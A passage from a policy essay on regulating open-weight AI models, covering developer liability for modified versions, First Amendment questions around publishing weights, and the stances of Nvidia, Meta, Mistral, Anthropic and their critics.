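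Holding the original developer responsible for every later version creates a different problem. S.B. 1047, the bill Newsom vetoed, would have kept the original developer responsible for most modified versions unless someone else spent more than $10 million on extensive fine-tuning. Developers of open models argued that they couldn't control what strangers did with them. The SAFE AI Act draft raises the issue again because, according to Hashim and colleagues, it would make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties. A fairer rule would make the original developer test for foreseeable changes, such as removing refusals, and hold whoever makes an unusual change responsible for it.

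### Is publishing weights protected speech?

Requiring approval before publishing weights may conflict with the First Amendment, which protects freedom of speech in the United States. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a case about export rules for encryption, a federal appeals court held that the amendment protects computer source code. A year later, in *Universal City Studios v. Corley*, another appeals court agreed that code can be speech but still upheld an order against posting a program that unlocked DVDs. It reasoned that the order targeted what the program did rather than what it expressed.

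Weights are harder to classify as speech than source code is. Programmers read and discuss source code, but nobody can follow an argument by reading a model's weights. However, researchers publish weights to share their findings, and others learn from them. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers the question unsettled but argues that any licensing system should include First Amendment protections.

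The result may depend on what the test measures. A court would probably treat a limit on a model's ability to break into computers as a rule about function, and uphold it if the government had a substantial interest and restricted no more speech than it needed to. A limit on a model's answers about explosives looks more like a rule about content, which courts review much more strictly.

In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the Supreme Court required a film censorship board to decide quickly and to go to court itself if it wanted to ban a film. The FRONTIER Act instead leaves it to the company to challenge an emergency order in court, and a judge can review a provisional order only if the company makes a constitutional claim. An open-weight developer would be well placed to make such a claim, so Congress would be wise to require the government to go to court promptly whenever an order stops the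 publication of weights.

### What open developers and their critics want

Nvidia organised the summer letter after the administration considered limits on open models, according to Masnick (2026) of the blog Techdirt. OpenAI and Google signed days after it appeared, once coverage had focused on their absence. Nvidia has a commercial interest in open models because customers who run their own models need chips. Its points about security could still be right, but the letter argues against restrictions and doesn't settle who should test an unusually capable model.

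Meta used to make the strongest case for openness among the large American companies. Mark Zuckerberg argued in 2024 that open models would be safer because more people could examine them. A year later he wrote that Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open source". Arthur Mensch, the head of Mistral, argued during negotiations over the EU's AI Act that the law should regulate products rather than models. Mistral later signed the whole EU code, including the chapter on outside evaluation, so at least one open developer considers that duty bearable.

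Others want the government to help American open developers. The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* calls Chinese laboratories the global default for open weights and proposes a legal safe harbour for American ones. Hedlin wants the United States to make safer open models a national priority. Congress could offer a safe harbour only to developers that let outsiders run hostile fine-tuning tests before the weights are published, which would give companies a reason to accept the tests even without a mandate.

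Supporters of stricter rules think the most capable weights should stay private. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, has compared publishing the largest models to selling nuclear weapons in an electronics shop. The Future of Life Institute would ban the most dangerous systems whether or not their weights were published. Anthropic, which has never released an open-weight model, didn't sign Nvidia's letter and said it opposed a ban. Masnick replied that the restrictions Anthropic wanted would remove what makes open models good. He is probably right that a meaningful safety condition would prevent the publication of some of the most capable models, because developers can't reliably safeguard weights that anyone can edit.
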